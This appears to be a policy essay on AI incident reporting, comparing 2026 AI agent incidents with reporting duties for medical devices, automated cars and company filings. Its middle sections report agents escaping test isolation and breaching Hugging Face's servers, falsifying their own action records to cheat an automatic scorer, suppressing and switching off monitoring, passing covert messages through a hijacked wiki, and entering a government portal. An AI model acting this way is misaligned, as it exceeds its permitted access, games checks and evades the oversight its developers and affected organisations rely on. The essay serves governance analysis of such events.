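Researchers may keep a flaw to themselves because they fear the developer's reaction. A researcher can only show that a model gives dangerous advice by getting it to do so, which may break the terms of service. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 study which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. It also reports that AI companies often block such research through restrictive terms or suspend people who report flaws.

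The usual remedy is a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support this for outside evaluators because it could reveal information that developers don't disclose. Cohere's disclosure policy already contains clear protections for legitimate research, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Companies reasonably worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. Rules of engagement address much of this concern, because someone who reports promptly and takes no customer data is easy to distinguish from someone who sells a jailbreak. A developer can make this promise only for itself, so the researcher would also need permission from the vendor and the hospital to test the hospital's chatbot.

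Developers worry that an open channel will fill up with mistakes, duplicates and complaints about the model's politics. The Microsoft figures are somewhat reassuring, since only 6.6% of the generative AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from automated monitors. But those people were engineers and cloud customers, and a form open to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users would attract much weaker reports. Standard forms and a separate queue for clinicians, deployers and researchers with a good record would help. Developers should still keep a queue for everyone else, or the patient would again have to call the hospital to report a problem.

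The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can read a report and do nothing. OpenAI heard its testers' doubts and launched anyway. If a report goes only to the developer, nobody else knows it exists. Security researchers set a date on which they will publish, which gives the company a reason to act. A patient has no comparable leverage, and a vendor that depends on the developer's model may not want to use any.

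A law could require developers to acknowledge each serious flaw report within a few days, say what they decided, and keep a record that a regulator can inspect. The developer would still be the first to hear about the flaw and would still choose how to fix it. This rule would burden developers much less than a duty to fix every reported flaw, but it wouldn't help with reports that stop at the hospital or the vendor, which would need their own duty to pass them on.

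## Which of the 2026 agent incidents the reporting rules covered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach injured nobody and shut down no infrastructure, and OpenAI had never released the model behind most of it. OpenAI still called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Over the next few months, it emerged that agents had also broken into other organisations' systems. These cases are the first real test of the reporting thresholds described so far, and the thresholds that depend on harm covered them poorly.

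### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. The company took the server offline, made some repairs and restarted the hacking tests two days later. The leaders of incident response didn't yet know how significant the messages between agents were.

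The information existed inside OpenAI but hadn't reached the people who could have acted on it. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and the company contained it and told law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

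OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July it began investigating after an alert about its own network. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

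That is faster than any of the state laws would have required. If New York's 72-hour deadline had been in force, OpenAI would have had until 23 July. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the company had already found the intruder and begun replacing its credentials before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

OpenAI took longer to notify some smaller victims. In a 28 July update to its first public report, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was still finding such cases and notifying the services' owners.

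### What OpenAI disclosed, and what METR could check

OpenAI described its first post, on 21 July, as preliminary. The post mentioned none of the warnings from May, June or early July, which became public five weeks later. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report from the same day says only that they *could* have.

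The first post also described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI corrected this to an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. Under EU law, the difference may determine whether there was a duty to report. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* still described the model as "released", even after the correction.

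An authority that received only the first account would therefore have been unaware of the missed warnings and misinformed about the model. California's law accepts a report of about that length and doesn't require the developer to update it.

OpenAI also let two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice and handed over more data after they pointed out gaps.

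The investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI set the terms. It chose the dates the team could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove anything non-public from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The team had so much material that it had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".

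The investigation covered what the agents did and why. Its main gap, for the study of reporting, is that it left out OpenAI's safeguards, the warnings in May and the company's response. METR also did not check OpenAI's report. CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, helped to validate some key findings, but the public account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, still comes from OpenAI.

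METR says its researchers worried that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in". The worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't need to be invited back, which is probably the best argument in this episode for the independent investigations that GovAI wants.

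### California's threshold

Three of the four clauses in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that none of those three applied. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only under several conditions.

They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably didn't apply, because this test measured hacking ability in a closed environment. The hardest condition to meet was that the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach caused no injuries and little financial loss, far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

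The August reports make the question harder to settle. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify and delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were targeting the automatic scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the team's member from Redwood, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. California could have argued that the scorer is one of the developer's controls. OpenAI could have replied that cheating in a test isn't the same as deceiving the company that set it.

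OpenAI's own statements also suggest that the breach demonstrated extra risk. The company has called it a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. California nevertheless decided that the breach fell below the threshold. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, thinks Newsom should have accepted his original bill.

An incident that better fits the deception clause came to light in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes the disclosure based on the state's lawsuit. This interference with a developer's monitoring apparently happened in ordinary internal work. The law would still require a materially increased catastrophic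 risk, and because reports to California are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote on 30 November that no escape had yet clearly met the state laws' definition.

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will make no difference to a breach like this one if it isn't reportable.

### Whether EU law required a report

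OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but whether it had to is disputed. Fischer and Presta think the duty is unclear, and they link to a *Lawfare* article by Bastians and Herbosch for the argument that the Act's definition wouldn't cover the attack. But Bastians and Herbosch say in their introduction that the article explains how the incident was reportable, and their doubts are about future incidents.

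A case like this could fail on at least three points. The first is whether the incident caused a listed harm. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and property damage was limited. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, so it would have had trouble arguing that the category was irrelevant.

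The second is whether the model was on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties in Article 55 apply to a model once its provider places it on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research prototype. OpenAI does sell the other model in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the test version ran with fewer safeguards. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. If the duty to report depends on the market condition, OpenAI's may have rested on that 5%, and a company whose unreleased model did the same thing alone might not have to report it to the AI Office.

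The third is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release, which doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how the exemption applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. The sensible reading is that a test stops being exempt when it reaches somebody else's servers, but no court has confirmed this.

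The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and supplying incomplete information can be grounds for a fine. This gives companies a reason to report fully, but it might also discourage them from reporting at all when it's unclear whether they have to, unless the Commission settles which escapes must be reported.

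OpenAI has filed a separate report about another incident. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such events. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report arrived, so it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI filed "without undue delay". He said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned remedies.

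The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Next Web concludes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that does no damage. A company that files anyway, as OpenAI did, decides for itself when to do so.

### The breach as a control incident

The breach is much easier to classify under the federal guidance on control incidents, published three months later. It was a control incident because OpenAI's agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and compromised the limits of the test. The definition doesn't mention agents acting on instructions from other agents, as some of these did, but neither OpenAI nor an attacker had given those instructions.

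The definition would also have covered much of the earlier activity. In late May, agents that should have been isolated were reaching the internet, and by 5 July they had taken over an internal server. Both look like actual control incidents, even though, as far as OpenAI knew, the agents hadn't yet harmed another company. Under a stricter reading, the May activity might be only a near miss, but the guidance also covers reporting near misses.

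The OECD's definition would probably include the July breach too, because the copied code and the rebuilt servers should count as harm. The OECD's definition and the one in the federal guidance fit the breach best, but neither obliges anyone to report it, because the OECD wrote its definition for counting incidents and the federal guidance is voluntary.

### How long other victims waited

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model gathering information about Australian healthcare costs entered non-public parts of the government's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI notified the agency that runs the service on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI had by then known for a month, and that it sent the notice to a general public inbox.

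OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what the model did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still checking that claim in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

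Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test at an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party heard from it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
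| Medicare statistics service | 18 June | About a month before it gave notice | 10 September | By 24 September |
| German wiki | Spring, for two months | Weeks before 5 September | Unclear | OpenAI's confirmation came on 5 September |
| Three companies hacked by Gemini | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | Unclear |

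Australia waited 84 days, and for roughly 50 of them OpenAI did not know there was anything to report. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of finding out, the government would still have waited more than two months. Most of the delay came before detection, as it did with the false tip in Philadelphia.

None of these events, including the real visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted, seems to meet California's threshold. The false tip is the most troubling because police can act on a tip and arrest someone. Under a test based on harm, the tip isn't reportable before an arrest, and even an arrest might not be enough without an injury.

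The Medicare case is harder to classify under the federal guidance, but OpenAI should have counted it as a control incident. The guidance is about limits set by the *operator*, and the model went past the government's access limits. However, operators can set limits implicitly, and someone who asks a model to research public spending presumably doesn't want it to enter closed parts of a government server.

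The Gemini case raises the question of who should report. The laboratory ran the test and was best placed to see what the agent did, while Google built the model and was better able to change it. The state laws put the duty on developers. There was the same split between tester and developer in late October, when agents run by a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, attempted exploits on Epoch AI's website. Epoch chose to publish an account of the attempt, which it did within about three weeks. A target with less interest in AI safety might have blocked the traffic and published nothing.

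### Apologies, investigations and a lawsuit

Australia's government was angrier about OpenAI's delay than about the data involved. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Prime Minister Albanese's criticism of the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Three other government systems may also have been affected.

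OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting until its investigation was complete. The Frontier Model Forum has raised this choice between a quick notice and a full analysis with governments, and here waiting for the analysis delayed notice to the victim by a month. The government was also somewhat slow. Albanese made the case public two weeks after the email, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

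In the United States, the most forceful response relied on older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He sued on 16 November. According to Boone, Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and that its conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards.

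None of the claims Boone describes is for failure to report. California could sue over an incident that its own reporting law didn't cover, but a lawsuit comes much later than an incident report and puts the two sides in dispute from the start. Federal computer-crime law may be less useful because, as Fischer and Presta note, it requires proof of *intentional* unauthorised access, which is difficult when no person chose the target.

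Bonta's complaint also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the October report about disabled monitoring and a later research paper which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Company lawyers will notice that OpenAI's openness supplied part of the case against it. Bonta would answer that the public doesn't know the extent of the problem because OpenAI has been too secretive. Both can be true, and together they are a good reason to protect the report itself while leaving the company liable for what its agents did.

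OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. OpenAI says it has also tightened its internal rules. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June might have had to stop the test if the system had rated the alert as severe.

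### Would a lower threshold have helped?

A duty to report control incidents would have applied to OpenAI about six weeks before the breach. Someone at the company would have had to write down what the agents were doing in late May, decide what it meant and probably get a manager's approval to send the report. The people who saw the problem and the people in charge of incidents weren't sharing what they knew, so preparing the report could have helped more than anything the government did with it.

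Hugging Face might have benefited directly from a notice in May. That month, during unrelated work, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between that activity and the July breach, but with a notice, Hugging Face would have known that another company's agents were using its platform without permission.

The staff who saw the June alert knew that agents were using an internal server in ways nobody had planned, but they judged that the test could continue. This weakens the argument, because staff who didn't think an event was worth stopping a test for might not have thought it worth reporting. A reporting duty works better if it lists observable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, and leaves less to the judgement of whoever is on call.

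Better monitoring might also have achieved more than any report. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after it knew what to look for.

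Nobody knows how many reports a lower threshold would produce. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly went against the intentions of their developers or users. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst. The researchers who spoke to Johnson thought there might be hundreds or thousands of escapes from test environments. An agency could handle dozens of short notices, but thousands would need the kind of sorting the nuclear regulator does.

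The publicised cases don't show how many incidents occurred. They became public through a victim's blog post, outside researchers, a newspaper's questions and companies' own reviews, and an incident that none of these uncovered would still be unknown. The cases are also weak evidence of which developer is safest. OpenAI appears most often in the table, but it has published a great deal about its failures, and a company that looked less carefully would have fewer to publish. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many agents each company ran and how much access those agents had.

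Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to detect and investigate the intrusion. It had AI-assisted monitoring and a security team, and it recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. When leading commercial models' safety filters blocked its attempt to analyse them, it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A dentist's office or a small charity could do almost none of this, and would probably have had nothing to report if an agent had spent the same weekend on its server.

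## Whether operators report incidents: medical devices, cars and company filings

It is too early to tell whether companies obey AI incident laws, but some older reporting duties cover products that contain AI. For decades, US manufacturers have had to report injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report crashes involving automated driving. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must warn investors about serious risks.

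Under-reporting is the gap between the events organisations should have reported and those they did. Measuring it requires a second, independent count of the events. In drug safety, researchers can get this count by searching patients' records for side effects, then check how many reached the regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

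That figure doesn't transfer directly to AI companies. The studies are old, and many of the doctors had no legal duty to report. But a doctor who suspects a side effect knows which drug the patient took, whereas someone harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved.

### What US law requires for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or predicts disease. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets different reporting duties for the companies that make or import devices and the facilities that use them.

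| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient clinic | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

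A manufacturer must report a death or injury if its device "may have caused or contributed to" the harm, even if it hasn't proved the link. It must report within five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. It must also check every complaint about a device to see whether the event is reportable. Doctors' private offices don't have to report.

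The malfunction rule requires manufacturers to report some near misses. If a radiologist catches an AI tool's misreading of a scan, the manufacturer may have to report the error, which the EU AI Act would not require. But the hospital doesn't have to tell the manufacturer about the error, so the manufacturer may never learn of it.

### Most AI devices have no reports

The FDA collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Early searches found very few reports about software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 on devices that consist of software alone, out of 5.1 million reports on all devices.

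*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic assessment of AI devices in MAUDE. It covers 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275) account for 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their table gives only 82% for the four largest product categories.

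These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that their manufacturers may be more careful about reporting, or that more people may use the products.

Later research confirms that few devices appear in incident records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, which covered only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and published safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 826 appeared in neither source.

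A device may have no reports because it is safe or because few hospitals use it. Recalls provide a rough check because they identify devices with an acknowledged problem. Of the 43 recalled devices in the study, 22 were among the 826 with no reports in either source.

This doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests and recall the product before a reportable event occurs. Ren and colleagues also had to search by device and manufacturer name, and may have missed reports that used different names. Still, anyone who relied on these reports to learn which AI devices had problems would have missed half of the recalled devices.

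Researchers have to search by name because regulators seldom label AI products. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of 20 databases from around the world in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* and found that most don't mark which devices use AI. The FDA keeps a separate list, but its threshold for "AI-enabled" is unclear. In many countries regulators rely on manufacturers to say whether a product uses AI, so marketing decisions can affect which products safety researchers count.

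### Reports that don't show whether AI was at fault

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) describes a review of 429 reports on AI devices. The reviewers judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25.2%). Another 148 (34.5%) didn't contain enough information to tell, so the true share could be anything up to about 60%, a range too wide to be much use to a regulator.

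Reuters found a similar problem in an investigation that appeared in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It identified at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may have concerned broken cables or used-up test strips, but a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen can't tell whether a sensor or an algorithm caused the error.

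An older analysis suggests that the main problem often lies outside the algorithm. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises a study of 266 reports from a six-year period. Of these, 82% involved trouble getting the right data into the system, and only 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. Mistakes in using the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients.

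Many reports lack basic facts. None of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied gave the location of the event, which matters because an AI model that works well at one hospital can fail at another with different patients. Almost a third lacked the event's date, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had sent the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

MAUDE's categories of malfunction, injury and death can also mislead. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report blamed the device. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly gave a patient the all-clear. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. Companies therefore sometimes over-report when the cause is uncertain.

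Reports can leave out the facts needed to tell whether a device caused harm, as with the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. At least ten people were reportedly injured, and two who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports show only that TruDi "was in use in a surgery where an adverse event took place" and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

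The rise is large enough to justify an investigation, but nobody outside the company can say how much of it is due to AI. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, the rate of problems may hardly have changed. *From model failure to system harm*, a September 2026 review, found that research on AI in healthcare still lacks an estimate of harm relative to how often people use these systems.

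Some failures can't appear in an individual report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients the same 80% and only 30 of them are ill, its estimates are far too high. A doctor who sees just one of the healthy patients has no malfunction to report.

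### Late reports

Manufacturers report a great deal. It has been easier to study whether they report on time than whether they report at all, because each report includes the date the company says it learned of the event.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of more than 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on all kinds of medical devices between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within the 30-day limit, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after six months. The remaining reports, almost one in six, had missing or invalid dates.

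In the analysis, about 600,000 reports, or roughly one in seven, definitely missed the deadline. BMJ Group announced a total of over 1.2 million late reports, but that includes about 685,000 without usable dates, some of which may have been on time.

Manufacturers filed 7% of death reports late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. They seem to treat deaths as more urgent, but they still filed 1,004 death reports late. Surprisingly, reports on the highest-risk devices were late more often than reports on low-risk devices (22.4% against 6.9% of reports with valid dates).

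Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. More than 3,000 manufacturers faced the same deadline, so this pattern doesn't fit the idea that the deadline is impractical or hard to understand. Something about those companies or their products must explain much of the delay, but the researchers couldn't identify it. They also had to rely on manufacturers' own statements about when they learned of each event, so a late report could be counted as on time if the manufacturer misreported that date.

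The analysis can't detect reports that manufacturers never filed, and there can be many of them. In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in which foam was breaking down. MedTech Dive, citing the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica, reports that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about the machines before it notified the FDA. The machines weren't AI products, but any AI company could also receive reports of a problem and fail to pass them on.

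### Hospitals rarely report

Hospitals see the patients but file very few of the reports. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts the share of US reports at about 0.5% for healthcare facilities and 0.7% for voluntary reporters. In Israel, medical institutions file between 3.3% and 8.6% of reports, depending on the year. This is still low, but it suggests that the US share isn't inevitable.

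The law explains some of the difference between the number of reports from hospitals and from manufacturers. A US hospital can meet its legal duty by telling the manufacturer about an injury, and the manufacturer then reports it to the FDA, so the count understates how often hospitals report injuries. The law can't explain all of the difference, because many health workers say in surveys that they have never reported a device problem to anyone.

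*A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals about medical devices. In 16 surveys with 4,881 respondents, an average of 45% had come across harm or problems involving a device. In 17 surveys with 5,373 respondents, an average of 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and the two averages come from partly different groups, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough estimate of the share of professionals who reported a problem after seeing one. These figures also overstate how often professionals report problems, since a nurse who has seen twenty and reported one counts as having reported.

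### Crashes involving automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, uses a simpler test for cars. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive a car by themselves, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

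For automated driving systems, NHTSA requires a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and at least one of these happened:

- someone died, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- somebody needed transport for medical treatment;
- an airbag went off or a vehicle had to be towed;
- there was property damage above a set level.

If another driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light hard enough to set off an airbag, the company must report the crash, and nobody has to decide whether the software caused it. Such a rule produces many reports of crashes in which the AI made no error, but it avoids the question of cause, which made a third of the medical reports in the 2024 review impossible to classify. It also prevents a company from avoiding a report by switching the system off just before impact.

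A 2025 amendment relaxed the rules. According to Mayer Brown (2025), companies previously had one day to report the worst crashes and ten days to file a second report, but since 16 June 2025 they have had five days to file a single report. According to a May 2026 Federal Register notice, less severe crashes go into monthly reports, and companies no longer have to send updates at fixed intervals when they have nothing new to report.

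The amendment also excluded some minor crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another car hitting a self-driving one and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious consequence. The exclusion seems sensible if the purpose is to find dangerous software. But a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could come from the new rules, so comparisons with earlier totals need to allow for the change.

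The amendment stopped requiring companies to file a "nothing to report" form in months when they had no crashes. This change is harder to defend, because the form takes a few minutes to file and a false one would have been easy to disprove once a crash came to light. A missing report can mean that nothing happened, that the company didn't know about a crash, or that somebody forgot to file.

### Cruise and Tesla

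On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first reports left out the dragging.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

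A simple reporting trigger got the Cruise crash into NHTSA's records, which is more than most AI incident laws would guarantee, but the report omitted the most important thing the software had done. A researcher who counted reports would still have recorded Cruise as complying, so reports in other industries may have similar omissions even where reporting rates are high.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit after it noticed that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The rules at the time mostly required Tesla to report a crash within one or five days of learning about it. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

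If that explanation is right, an error in the company's own software delayed its reports, even though its cars are among the best connected in the world. Otherwise, the cause was something worse. Either way, NHTSA could spot the delay because each report gives both the crash date and the filing date. Many proposed AI incident forms could easily include the incident date and the filing date too.

The crash reports share one of MAUDE's weaknesses. Some cars send data to their maker automatically, while other makers learn of a crash only if an owner or lawyer complains. A company that collects more data will probably report more crashes per car, even if its software is no worse. NHTSA also warns that totals in some of its charts can exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies or sources may report the same crash.

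### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to describe their "material" risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or keep the company's shares. Companies can be held liable for misleading statements in them, so these filings ought to be more reliable than a corporate blog.

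*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,229 company filings with 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Language models sorted the incidents and passages from the filings into 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked samples mostly agreed with them. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company that had built or deployed the system had filed both before and after the event.

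The companies mentioned the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident in 44.5% of cases, and only afterwards in 5.2%. In half of the cases, they mentioned it neither before nor after. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%).

The 44.5% includes a November 2024 incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of that type of risk in general terms. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings before and after the changes contained no matching risk.

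In a smaller 2026 study cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, Chincholikar and Chawla reached a similar result. They matched 307 documented incidents to 21 US-listed companies and found that the companies had specifically identified only four (1.3%) in their filings within a year.

These percentages aren't rates of lawbreaking, because the SEC's rules protect investors and give a company no general duty to list the people its products have harmed. An incident that seriously harms someone may have no visible effect on a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk before only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that single incidents may not be material for companies of that size, and they don't treat a missing disclosure as a violation.

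The kinds of harm that companies mention support this explanation. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, gave false information or suffered an attack, but only 2% of those involving disinformation, damage to the news ecosystem or concentration of power. A carmaker whose software causes crashes can expect recalls and lawsuits, whereas nobody in particular can sue over a general decline in the quality of online news.

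Disclosure in company filings has become more common. Companies did not mention the type of risk, either before or after the incident, in 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. But many of the new warnings are vague. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk before an incident, it left the relevant passage unchanged afterward 45% of the time and made only general edits another 44% of the time.

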